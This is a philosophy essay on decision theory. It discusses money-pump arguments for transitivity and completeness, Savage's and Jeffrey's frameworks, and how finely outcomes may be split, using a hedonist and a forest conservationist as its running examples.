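Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works against agents who reason like this, by repeating offers that the agent turns down. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out, however, backward induction in such cases assumes that you would choose rationally, and trust yourself to go on doing so, even after you had already made an irrational choice. Their own pump avoids this assumption by asking for the payment first. In the forest case, you hold A and know that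 up to three offers are coming:

1. You can give up an oak and stop trading, which leaves you with A−, or you can refuse and hear the next offer.
2. You can take B and stop, or refuse and hear the last offer.
3. You can take C, or keep A.

If you reached the last offer, you would take C over A. Refusing B would therefore leave you with C, and you prefer B to C, so you would take B. This means refusing the first offer would leave you with B. You prefer A− to B, so you accept the first offer and give up the oak, although you could have kept the whole forest by refusing all three offers.

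Because your payment ends the trading, we can make the weaker assumption that you stay rational as long as you have made no irrational choice. We don't have to predict what you would do after a mistake. Suppose you could reach the last offer without an irrational choice. You would then take C, so it was irrational to refuse B, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose you could reach the second offer without an irrational choice. Since refusing B would be irrational, you would take it. But you prefer A− to B, so it was irrational to refuse A−, which is again a contradiction. It is therefore irrational to refuse the first offer.

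The same scheme works on someone with the opposite cycle. They hold B, and the three offers are B−, A and C, where B− is B without a concert ticket they would have enjoyed using. They would take C over B at the end, so they would take A over C before that, and so they give up the ticket at the start. This agent gives up some of their own pleasure instead of part of the forest.

Gustafsson assumes that some loss is small enough for the agent to accept in order to get A rather than B. He notes that pleasure may come in smallest noticeable steps, and a hedonist might refuse to give up even one step to get A rather than B. In that case, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a loss instead of a certain one. The same remedy works for a conservationist who thinks a whole oak is too much to give up.

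McClennen's resolute agent is harder to deal with. An agent who decides to refuse all three offers, and sticks to this even when they would now prefer C to A, keeps the whole forest. Gustafsson objects that a rational choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, not on earlier plans or options that are gone. He calls this principle *Decision-Tree Separability* and defends it later in his book. If McClennen is right that a rational agent can stick to its plan, agents with either cycle can avoid the pump, since both can follow a plan.

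Few people meet a trader like this, but Gustafsson doesn't think that matters, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on the situations you end up in. In an earlier paper he removed the trader by having Mr. S. choose once from all three contracts. Whichever contract Mr. S. picks, he prefers another. Levy objects that preferences between two options at a time don't settle what someone prefers when all three are available, so Mr. S. could pick one at random, or rank the three afresh, and be satisfied. Someone choosing among all three forest outcomes could do the same, whichever cycle they had. If Levy is right, circular preferences are less clearly irrational than they seem. That would weaken the case for transitivity, but it would not make hedonism any more rational than concern for the forest.

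### Deception about the forest

World-directed agents may still seem easier to exploit, because other people can deceive them about whether they got what they paid for. Suppose a swindler takes the conservationist's money, sells the timber and sends her photographs of healthy trees. She has lost her money and the forest, and she may never find out. A man who pays for a massage soon knows whether it was pleasant, so caring only about how life feels would seem to protect an agent from this kind of fraud.

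Donors to distant causes do have trouble checking what happens to their money. But a loss of this kind is not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, because he requires the agent to know the whole set-up before the first offer. In his view, an exploiter who relies on knowledge the agent lacks may succeed even if the agent is rational. He also reports Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter acts as the agent expects. The swindle fails this test too, since the conservationist expects the swindler to protect the forest.

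A conservationist who knew what the swindler was going to do would not pay him. She ranks the three outcomes A, C, B, so there is no cycle for anyone to exploit. If she holds A and knows every offer in advance, she turns down C, B and any version of A with fewer trees. The fraud worked because she had a false belief. Suppose the swindler tells her his scheme gives the forest a 90% chance of survival when it gives 10%, and an honest organization could have offered 60%. With a utility of 1 if the forest survives and 0 if it doesn't, she picks the scheme because she calculates its expected utility as 0.9, when it is actually 0.1. She ranked the lotteries correctly as they were described to her, but the swindler's description was false. If she suspected fraud, she could lower the 90% and then rank the scheme like any other lottery.

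People can cheat hedonists in the same way. A firm could promise a hedonist a pleasant belief about the forest, take his money and do nothing. He would feel miserable, but after the drug he would not remember buying anything, so he would not know he had been cheated. Even without the drug, a hedonist who discovers that his holiday is unpleasant still doesn't get the pleasant one he paid for.

The conservationist could avoid fraud about the forest by ceasing to care about it, but by her own standards this would be a bad choice, because she would also stop protecting it. The difficulty of checking on the forest gives her a reason to pay for inspections. It would give her a reason to change her aim only if she already cared more about not being cheated than about the trees.

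### Preferences with gaps

So far every agent has been able to rank any two outcomes. Many people who care about a forest and also about their own peace of mind might say that they can't compare the two. They don't prefer A to B or B to A, but they aren't indifferent either. If they were indifferent, losing a single oak from A would make them prefer B. Instead, they prefer A to A−, which has one fewer oak, but find A− just as hard to compare with B. Gustafsson calls this a *preferential gap*.

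Preferential gaps violate completeness, so Gustafsson needs a separate money pump against them. Suppose the agent holds A and will be able to swap it for B, then B for A−. It doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−, so each swap may seem acceptable. If it makes both, it loses an oak for nothing. But its preferences don't make it accept both, so this pump can fail.

To force a loss, Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution. Roughly, if you can have something now, you should not give it up for a later choice between a soured version of it and something you don't prefer to that soured version. He argues that someone who swaps A for B and then B for A− must have chosen irrationally at some point. The second swap wasn't irrational, because A was no longer available and they had no preference between B and A−, so the first swap must have been. Whether that swap was irrational can't depend on what the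 agent does afterwards, so it was irrational even if the agent then keeps B.

With precaution in place, four offers are enough. The agent again starts with A:

1. It can give up one oak and stop (A−), or go on.
2. It can give up two oaks and stop (A−−), or go on.
3. It can take B and stop, or go on.
4. It can keep A, or take B−, which is B without the concert ticket.

At the last offer the agent might choose either A or B−, since it can't compare them. As a precaution, it therefore takes B at the third offer to avoid risking B−. At the second offer it might choose either A−− or B. So at the first offer it accepts A−, again as a precaution, to avoid risking the loss of two oaks. It gives up an oak, although it could have kept the whole forest by going on each time and choosing A at the end.

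*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent with preferential gaps can adopt the policy of never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the four-offer pump, an agent that has refused to give up one oak will also refuse to give up two, and an agent that has turned down B will not take B−. It always ends up with A or B and loses nothing. The policy never makes the agent choose against a preference here, because the agent has no preference between any option the policy rules out and the alternative. An agent that knows it will follow the policy doesn't need to take precautions. Petersen has since given a formal rule of this kind and argued that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

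Gustafsson's answer again relies on Decision-Tree Separability. When the agent chooses between A− and B, it can no longer have A, and Gustafsson regards its earlier refusal of A as a sunk cost. Thornley's policy requires the agent to take that refusal into account. Taking the past into account seems easier to defend here than with circular preferences, because Thornley's agent uses the past only to decide between options that its preferences leave open, whereas McClennen's resolute agent has to act against a preference it has at the time. But someone who accepts separability without exceptions will reject both.

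Either way, the dispute is about whether options an agent has turned down can affect what it should do now, and those options could be of any kind. The agent in the example can't compare a forest with a feeling, but a hedonist might be just as unable to compare serenity with triumph, or a conservationist to compare a forest with a coral reef. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), an earlier Gustafsson paper, uses the choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law, which might involve both kinds of concern. Thornley's policy would protect all of these people, and Gustafsson's precaution would leave them all open to exploitation.

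Much depends on who is right, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence, and his related argument for continuity, all assume completeness. His argument against cycles of strict preference does not, so it applies to both forest cycles even if Thornley is right. But if he is right, an agent could also escape the cycles by not ranking A, B and C against one another at all. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, many decision theorists reject completeness and require only that an agent's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the agent could fill in the gaps without becoming incoherent. Someone who leaves all three outcomes unranked meets this condition, because they could fill in the gaps with the hedonist's ranking, the conservationist's, or any of the other four.

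## Savage's omelet and outcomes defined as states of the person

The donors who chose between the ranger service and the reassurance firm knew the chance of every outcome, but real donors have to judge the chances themselves. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) extended expected utility theory to such people. His theory separates the state of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from the consequences of acting, which the agent cares about. But he calls the consequences "states of the person", which can make the theory seem to cover only agents who care about themselves.

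### The omelet and the theorem

Savage imagines that your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl when you offer to finish making the omelet. A sixth egg, which might be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and you must either use it or waste it. You have three options.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet; five good eggs destroyed |
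| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet; a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet; a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet; one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The columns are *states*. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a set of states is an *event*. The entries are *consequences*, which correspond to von Neumann and Morgenstern's outcomes. An *act* is a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for example, assigns a six-egg omelet to the state in which the egg is good and the loss of five good eggs to the state in which it is rotten. If you also didn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, there would be four states, one for each combination of answers to the two questions.

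The agent ranks acts. Savage proves that if the ranking satisfies his seven postulates, there are probabilities P and utilities u such that

f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)).

The sums apply to problems with finitely many states. Savage's postulates require infinitely many, so the full theorem uses integrals. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary.

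The probabilities are the agent's own opinions, which Savage infers from bets. Suppose someone holding a brown egg and a white egg can win a dollar by naming one that turns out to be good. He will get two fresh eggs whatever happens, so only the dollar is at stake. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good. This method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him whichever egg is good. The formula makes the same assumption about every consequence, since u(f(s)) depends only on what the agent gets, not on the state in which the agent gets it. Decision theorists call this *state-independence*.

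### What Savage says about consequences

Savage defines a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person". He says it might involve money, life, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others, the will of God, or anything else that could concern the person. He suggests calling consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", and much later in the book he describes them in passing as "sure experiences of the deciding person".

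Savage's list of outcomes includes the well-being of others, which is not a state of the person in any ordinary sense. His label "states of the person" more likely separates the role of what the agent cares about from the role of what it is uncertain about. The label could be read literally if other people's well-being counted only when the person experiences it in some way. But Savage's list ends with whatever could concern the person, and people can be concerned about things they will never experience.

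Savage's later remark about experiences comes from his discussion of a man called Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Savage points out that owning the convertible is not really a sure consequence, because its value to Jones depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm. Savage is emphasizing "sure", in contrast to uncertain prospects rather than to facts outside Jones's mind.

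Savage's postulates do not require this broad reading. As Dietrich observes, outcomes should ideally capture everything that ultimately matters, but the postulates allow much cruder ones. So we can ask how the theory treats someone who cares about a forest if we read the label narrowly, counting only experiences as consequences and leaving everything about the forest to the state.

### Saving the forest unnoticed

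Suppose you have to press one of two buttons. The left button sends a guard to the forest and the right one does nothing. Loggers may come this winter, and if they do, the forest will survive only if it has a guard. The buttons feel the same to press, a drug will erase your memory of the choice, and you will believe that the forest still stands whether or not it does.

| | Loggers come | No loggers come |
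|---|---|---|
| Left button | forest stands; you believe it stands | forest stands; you believe it stands |
| Right button | forest felled; you believe it stands | forest stands; you believe it stands |

If consequences are only experiences, we have to delete the first half of every entry, which makes the two rows identical. Savage sees no point in distinguishing acts that have the same consequences in every state, so he identifies an act with the function from states to consequences. Saving the forest and letting loggers fell it are then the same act. The conservationist's preference for the left button doesn't violate any postulate, because we can't express it as a preference between two acts. Anyone who adopts the narrow reading has therefore assumed experience-indifference, that an agent must be indifferent between outcomes that feel the same, before stating any postulates.

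In Savage's framework, an act determines what the agent gets in each state but does not affect which state is true. If "the forest stands" is a state, neither button can bring it about, so making the forest's fate a state doesn't help.

### A concern that cancels

People also care about things they cannot affect. Suppose that a fire has either destroyed the forest or spared it, and you don't know which. Let the value of having experience e in state s be v(s) + w(e), where v reflects your concern for the forest and w your concern for your experiences. The expected value of an act f is then

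Σ P(s)[v(s) + w(f(s))] = Σ P(s)v(s) + Σ P(s)w(f(s)).

The first sum on the right doesn't contain f, so it is the same for every act, and only the second sum can affect your ranking.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the forest survived, and its survival is worth 100 to you. This evening you can open a letter and learn what happened, an experience worth 1 if the news is good and 0 if it is bad, or you can leave the letter unopened and watch a comedy, which is worth 0.5 either way. The letter has an expected value of 0.4 × 101 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.4, and the comedy has 0.4 × 100.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 40.5, so you watch the comedy. A hedonist who values these experiences as you do, but places no value on the forest's survival itself, would value the letter at 0.4 and the comedy at 0.5, and so would make the same choice by the same margin.

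An observer who mistakenly thought you were a hedonist would still correctly predict how you spend your evening. To discover the mistake, the observer would have to offer you an act that could save the forest. But if outcomes are defined only as states of the person, that act looks the same as one that does nothing.

The conservationist fares worse, because she doesn't mind which experiences she has. If only experiences count as consequences, she counts as indifferent between all acts, despite her devotion to the forest. This violates the postulate that the agent must strictly prefer at least one consequence to another. Savage says of someone with no preferences that "the person simply doesn't care what happens to him". He thinks this imaginable, especially if we restrict what counts as a consequence, but he rules it out as uninteresting.

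The mixed agent cares about both the forest and its own belief, but its utilities for the two are not additive. In the earlier table, believing that the forest stands adds 0.3 to this agent's utility if the belief is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose the agent thinks the forest is as likely to have survived as not. Arranging to hold the belief if the forest survived is then worth 0.15, and arranging to hold it if the forest burned is worth 0.1. An agent who valued the belief equally in both cases, but thought the forest had a 60% chance of having survived, would rank all these acts the same way. Since Savage's formula uses state-independent utilities, anyone who applied it would conclude that the mixed agent's probability of survival is 60%, when it is 50%.

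Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains this kind of error with a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann sketched in correspondence with Savage. Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we offer him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances. If he would enjoy everything half as much without her, he would rather win money if she lives than if she dies, so he will seem more optimistic than he is. Yet his preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-dependent utilities*, likewise note that the "unique" probability in theorems like Savage's depends on what we choose to count as a constant outcome. Even if an agent's preferences fit the formula perfectly with experiences as the only consequences, she may still care about something else.

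### A belief that has value only when true

Savage's third postulate requires an agent to rank consequences the same way in every state. More precisely, conditional on any event that the agent doesn't treat as virtually impossible, it must prefer one consequence to another if and only if it prefers the first overall.

Many people who want to believe that the forest stands want this belief only if it is true. Suppose the belief is worth 3 to an agent if the forest stands and nothing if the forest is gone. The agent could instead have a good dinner and no news of the forest, which is worth 1 whether or not the forest stands.

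| Experience | The forest stands | The forest has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that it stands | 3 | 0 |
| Good dinner, no news | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the agent's probability that the forest stands, strictly between 0 and 1. Overall, the belief is worth 3p and the dinner is worth 1. If p is above one third, the agent prefers the belief overall but prefers the dinner given that the forest is gone. If p is below one third, it prefers the dinner overall but prefers the belief given that the forest stands. If p is exactly one third, it is indifferent overall but not in either state. So the agent violates the third postulate for every value of p.

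The example needs the dinner because, if the only experiences available once the forest had gone were a false pleasant belief and a true painful one, both worth 0, the agent would be indifferent between all acts given that event. Savage would then classify the event as *null*, his term for events that an agent considers virtually impossible, and the third postulate doesn't apply to null events. Baccelli describes a version of Mr. Smith who would care about nothing if his wife died, and who therefore appears, on Savage's definition, to be certain that she will live.

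Mr. Smith can also violate the fourth postulate, which says that the size of a prize must not affect which event someone would rather bet on to win it. Baccelli supposes that Mr. Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that a sum of money is worth its face value to him if his wife lives and only its square root if she dies. Mr. Smith thinks she is equally likely to live or die. He can bet on her death, or on another event that has a 10% chance and can only happen if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bet on the 10% event is worth 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 5. With a prize of $9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5. He therefore changes his bet when the prize changes, although his opinion of her chances stays the same.

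None of this behaviour seems irrational. Baccelli argues that the fourth postulate is a condition for measuring beliefs in a certain way, and that reason does not require a person's attitude to risk to be the same in every state. Savage is similarly tolerant of an apparent violation of the third postulate. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if the picnic were away from water. Savage says that consequences, in his sense, are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than ownership of the bathing suit.

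### Writing the forest into the consequence

We can treat the forest the same way, by splitting the consequence "believing that the forest stands" into believing it truly and believing it falsely. The agent who wanted only a true belief gives these utilities of 3 and 0, which no longer depend on anything left out of the description. The two buttons become different acts, and the conservationist has preferences again. According to Baccelli, Savage also replied to the case of Mr. Smith in this way, by replacing a consequence like "$50" with "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Decision theorists defend their axioms against many other counterexamples by redescribing outcomes. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) examines this strategy, which raises the question of how finely we may divide outcomes.

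The repair commits Savage's theory to impossible acts. Savage defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between two *constant acts*, which give the agent the same consequence in every state. If one consequence is good news (a true belief that the forest stands), its constant act must provide that true belief even in the state where fire has destroyed the forest. The method for finding probabilities leads to even stranger acts. To test how likely the agent thinks the fire is, we could offer a prize if it happened. If the prize is the good news, the forest survives only if fire has destroyed it. Baccelli notes that the same redescription creates infinitely many impossible acts in Mr. Smith's case.

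The omelet example contains an act of this kind. One consequence in the example is a five-egg omelet with one good egg destroyed. A constant act would have to produce this consequence even when the sixth egg is rotten, but then there is no spare good egg to destroy.

One could reply that the agent only has to rank constant acts, not be able to perform them. The earlier lottery over peace in Syria was also meant only for ranking, but it was at least possible. It is much less clear what an agent is comparing when an option contradicts itself.

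Experiences have an advantage here, because an agent can believe that the forest stands whether or not it does, so an act can produce this belief in every state. This only makes the agent's probabilities easier to measure. A hedonist might see it as a reason to keep to the narrow reading, but it has no obvious bearing on what the agent should care about. The advantage is also incomplete, because some states concern the agent's own mind. In a state in which the agent never forgets the buttons, no act can give it the experience of having forgotten them.

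Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries don't have this problem. A 30% chance of good news is a chance of the whole outcome, including the forest, so nobody has to combine it with a state in which the forest has burned. Baccelli favours a method due to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that uses this feature. Besides ranking ordinary bets, Mr. Smith ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", using the probabilities stated in the lottery instead of his own. Comparing the two rankings can separate his beliefs from his utilities.

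None of these lotteries is contradictory, but Mr. Smith has to compare, for example, a lottery that gives his wife a 90% chance of survival with one that gives her a 20% chance. No experimenter could give him that choice, so economists who want to define preferences by choices will find the method hard to accept. The conservationist may mind less, because her preferences about the forest were already rankings of imagined outcomes.

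### Jeffrey's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that needs no constant acts, because it doesn't divide things into states, consequences and acts. The agent ranks *propositions*, such as "the forest stands", "I will believe that it stands" and "I pay the rangers". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. As Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, set it out, each proposition α has a probability P(α) and a desirability V(α). If α and β cannot both be true, then

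V(α or β) = [P(α)V(α) + P(β)V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)].

In other words, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent gives good news a probability of 30%, false alarm 10%, false comfort 20% and bad news 40%. With the utilities from the earlier table, the formula gives these desirabilities:

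| Proposition | Conservationist | Hedonist |
|---|---|---|
| The forest stands | 1 | 0.75 |
| I will believe that it stands | 0.6 | 1 |
| I will believe that it has gone | 0.2 | 0 |
| The forest has gone | 0 | 0.33 |

The hedonist prefers that the forest stand, because he is then more likely to have the pleasant belief. The conservationist prefers to have the pleasant belief, because it is a sign that the forest stands. They still rank more detailed propositions differently, such as false alarm (the forest stands but the person believes it is gone) and false comfort (the forest is gone but the person believes it stands). Both can satisfy Jeffrey's theory, which has no separate category of consequences that someone could restrict to experiences.

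The impossible acts also disappear, because "the forest stands and the forest has gone" is a contradiction, and Bolker leaves the contradictory proposition out of the ranking. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, says Jeffrey's theory improves on Savage's because it also applies when the probabilities of states depend on the agent's acts. The conservationist can therefore treat the forest's survival as a state and still prefer the act that makes it more likely.

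Jeffrey's theory loses uniqueness, because different probabilities can fit the same preferences. The conservationist ranks propositions by how likely the forest is to be standing if they are true. If we multiply her probabilities for good news and false alarm by 1.5, and those for false comfort and bad news by two thirds, they become 45%, 15%, 13⅓% and 26⅔%, which still add up to 100%. The odds that the forest stands become 2.25 times as high given any proposition that leaves open whether it stands, so the order of the propositions doesn't change. In the table, 0.6 becomes about 0.77 and 0.2 becomes 0.36, while 1 and 0 stay the same. We therefore cannot tell from her preferences whether she thinks the forest has a 40% or a 60% chance of standing. Savage's theorem would give a single probability, but as Mr. Smith's case shows, it does so by assuming state-independence.

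Mongin and Baccelli discuss two ways to make the probabilities unique again. Bolker showed that they are unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit, but Mongin and Baccelli consider this condition artificial. The philosopher James Joyce adds a second ranking, of propositions by how probable the agent finds them, and requires it to fit the agent's preferences. Mongin and Baccelli object that decision theorists have traditionally derived beliefs from preferences alone, a tradition that Joyce rejects.

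They also object that Jeffrey's theory requires every proposition except the contradiction to have a probability above zero, and that one of Bolker's two axioms for preferences seems to have no justification except that the proof needs it. They doubt, too, that blurring the distinction between states, consequences and acts solves the problem of how to describe them. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) nevertheless extends the theory with conditional propositions.

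The lack of uniqueness doesn't make it harder to say what the conservationist cares about, because she ranks the four detailed outcomes the same way with either set of probabilities.

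## Maurice's holiday, the Allais choices and how finely outcomes are told apart

Savage's theory could represent a concern for the forest only after we split the consequence "believing that the forest stands" into believing it truly and believing it falsely. Decision theorists call this *reindividuation*, because it changes the individuation of outcomes, the rule for whether two descriptions count as one outcome or two. Someone can satisfy the axioms under one rule and violate them under another, so a hedonist who chose the rule could make other people look incoherent.

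### Maurice's cycle

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice who is choosing a holiday. In Filipović's version of the story (*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, 2024), Maurice has a reason for each of his preferences.

| Maurice's options | He prefers | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home or visiting Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
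| Visiting Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering or staying at home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't strike him as cowardly, because he thinks of it as cultured.

These preferences go round in a circle, but Maurice doesn't seem irrational. The usual explanation is that "staying at home" covers two outcomes. It is cowardly to stay at home instead of mountaineering, but not instead of visiting Rome. If we list the two separately, Maurice's ranking is

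home (not a coward) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (a coward).

The cycle has gone, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would represent the ranking.

Mamou repeats a similar case from Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one to be polite. The outcome to split is taking the big apple, because it leaves the host an orange in one choice and only a small apple in another. Such cycles can arise whenever an agent cares about several things and one of them matters only in some comparisons.

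### Unlimited splitting and the money pump

Filipović also describes an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He likes the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Renault, but hates it when he could have had Volkswagen. If Maurice may split "home", Herb may apparently split "Fiat":

Fiat (instead of Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (instead of Volkswagen).

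We can do the same with any cycle by labelling each option with the one the agent would turn down to get it. "Home instead of Rome" then occurs only in the choice against "Rome instead of home", and every other outcome likewise occurs in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, and now no two choices do. If we give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent takes and 0 to whatever it leaves, every choice between two options maximises utility, whatever the pattern. Broome calls this the *emptiness problem*, because transitivity doesn't rule out any choices if we can always split outcomes further. Filipović points out that independence and continuity face the same problem.

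Splitting outcomes also affects the money pump, which might seem to constrain Herb. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip. A trader charges him a small fee to swap it for a trip to Rome, and another to swap Rome for staying at home. The trader then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Refusing would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third fee to accept. He ends up with his original ticket and less money, even though his ranking of the four outcomes is transitive.

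Broome thinks this trick is unfair, because the last offer turns an honourable stay at home into a cowardly one. He says it is "as though you stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović objects that the trader uses no knowledge that Maurice lacks. But if Maurice knew about all the offers in advance, he would stop at Rome, because he could predict that staying at home would become cowardly. The trader gets all three fees only if Maurice doesn't know the last offer is coming, so Broome seems to be right about this pump.

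Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed their pump for agents with foresight, and it asks for the payment first. Maurice is at home and can pay a small fee to hear no offers. Otherwise he will hear an offer of Rome and, if he refuses it, an offer of mountaineering. He would accept mountaineering if he got that far, so he would accept Rome to avoid it, and so he pays the fee to stay at home. If "home" is one outcome, he has paid for something he could have kept for free. If it is two, he hasn't, because keeping his home for free would have meant turning down the mountains and being a coward. He has bought a stay at home without cowardice, which he could not have got in any other way. (If paying to avoid the question is cowardly too, he will refuse to pay and go to Rome.)

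Herb could give the same excuse, and so could anyone else with cyclic preferences. A money pump can therefore show that someone is irrational only after we have decided which outcomes count as the same. In a LessWrong discussion titled *a confusion about preference orderings*, one contributor argues similarly that the money-pump argument assumes outcomes coarse enough to trade and preferences that earlier trades don't affect.

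### Broome's limit on splitting

Broome proposes splitting outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. In an equivalent version, we may split outcomes as finely as we like, but an agent must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier. Broome calls this a requirement of indifference.

Herb is irrational under both versions, assuming that the shares he turned down make no rational difference to the ones he bought. In the first version, "Fiat" is a single outcome and his preferences are cyclic. In the second, there are two Fiat outcomes but he must be indifferent between them, which is inconsistent with ranking one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen. Maurice may not be irrational, because Broome ties justifiers to how good an outcome is. If staying at home instead of mountaineering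 really is cowardly, it is worse than staying at home instead of visiting Rome.

Broome thinks this argument refutes moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rational. Moderate Humeans want transitivity to rule out some patterns of choice, so they need a limit on how finely outcomes can be told apart. But under any such limit, rationality forbids some agents to prefer one particular thing to another, even when the preference fits with all their others. Humeans think rationality never forbids such a preference. Broome concludes that they must either accept that rationality allows any pattern of choices or stop being Humeans.

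It is hard to say what counts as a justifier. Filipović imagines Maurice at home on his holiday, watching a documentary about mountains and feeling silly because he has refused to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat isn't. If feeling silly is not a justifier, Maurice might ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Filipović suspects that Broome would not count it, because Broome says of another example that a comparison can bring new considerations to mind without changing how good an outcome is.

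### Can coherence do without the limit?

James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 that transitivity still constrains an agent after outcomes are split. Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs, but he can face only three of them as real choices. He can never choose between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, because turning down mountaineering would make him a coward. According to Dreier, Maurice can still ask himself which of the two he would like more. If he would prefer mountaineering, his ranking violates transitivity. Savage's theory already requires preferences of this sort, since under it agents must rank constant acts that nobody could perform.

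Mamou objects that some reasonable people would fail Dreier's test. Mauricette prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences form a cycle much like Maurice's, but she would not prefer home to mountaineering even if cowardice didn't come into it. Dreier could answer that she should split "Rome" instead, and ask whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to home. Mamou thinks it is too demanding to make agents check every such comparison, but completeness already requires them to have a ranking of all their outcomes.

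The more serious difficulty is that Herb can pass the test, because he may well prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen when he imagines the comparison. Dreier's test can identify someone who splits outcomes as an excuse and lacks the preferences to match, but it doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

Mamou defends moderate Humeanism by arguing that decision theory takes the list of outcomes as given. Anyone who applies the theory assumes that the list includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can claim this for the list with one "home" or for the list with two, but not for both. He is irrational if the first list is complete, but not if the second is. Mamou thinks that a separate theory of representation should decide between the lists, and that Broome is therefore blaming decision theory for not answering a question outside its scope.

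He illustrates the division of labour with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. Most people choose saving 200 for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the options are instead 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody dies, most choose the gamble. We can call these people inconsistent only if we assume that "200 saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome to them.

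Filipović replies that Herb cares about which shares he turned down, so his complete list would include two Fiat outcomes and he would count as rational. Forbidding labels like "instead of Volkswagen" wouldn't prevent this, because Herb could find another reason to distinguish them. He might think Italian shares do badly compared with German ones because of the two countries' history in the Second World War.

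But Filipović also says that Herb's only aim is a good return. If that is true, a complete list of what he cares about would mention only returns, and his cycle would be irrational. If he minds having turned down Volkswagen, apart from any effect on his returns, he is certainly odd but less clearly irrational. Both versions of Herb make the same choices, so we would need some other way to find out what he cares about.

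In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition's desirability doesn't depend on how we divide the proposition up. As Mamou explains, the desirability of "I stay at home" depends on how likely Maurice thinks it is that staying would make him a coward. With the utilities above, the desirability is 3 when the alternative is Rome and he is sure he wouldn't be a coward, and 0 when the alternative is mountaineering and he is sure he would be. The apparent cycle is then a change in what he believes about staying at home. But we could describe Herb in the same way, so Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle which distinctions are legitimate either.

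Filipović (2023) argues in an earlier paper, *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, that Humeans who adopt Mamou's defence can no longer use money pumps to justify the axioms, while those who reject it have to accept Broome's conclusions. Filipović's later paper recommends that we stop splitting outcomes by the alternatives. "Home" is then one outcome, Maurice's preferences are cyclic, and transitivity is not a requirement of reason in every situation. Maurice could take the first acceptable holiday he is offered, and no trader could lead him through a cycle of trades. But no utility function represents his preferences, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no longer applies to him.

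### Splitting outcomes only when they feel different

A hedonist can take advantage of this dispute by proposing that, if splitting needs a limit, two outcomes should count as different only when they feel different to the agent. This sounds like a sensible way to count outcomes, and it even seems to allow Maurice's split, because he would presumably feel ashamed at home after turning down the mountains.

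But Maurice minds being a coward, which is different from feeling like one. To separate the two, suppose he answers invitations by ticking a box, and a pill immediately erases his memory of what he turned down.

| How Maurice comes to stay at home | Is he a coward? | Does he feel like one? |
|---|---|---|
| He turns down Rome | No | No |
| He turns down mountaineering and remembers | Yes | Yes |
| He turns down mountaineering and takes the pill | Yes | No |

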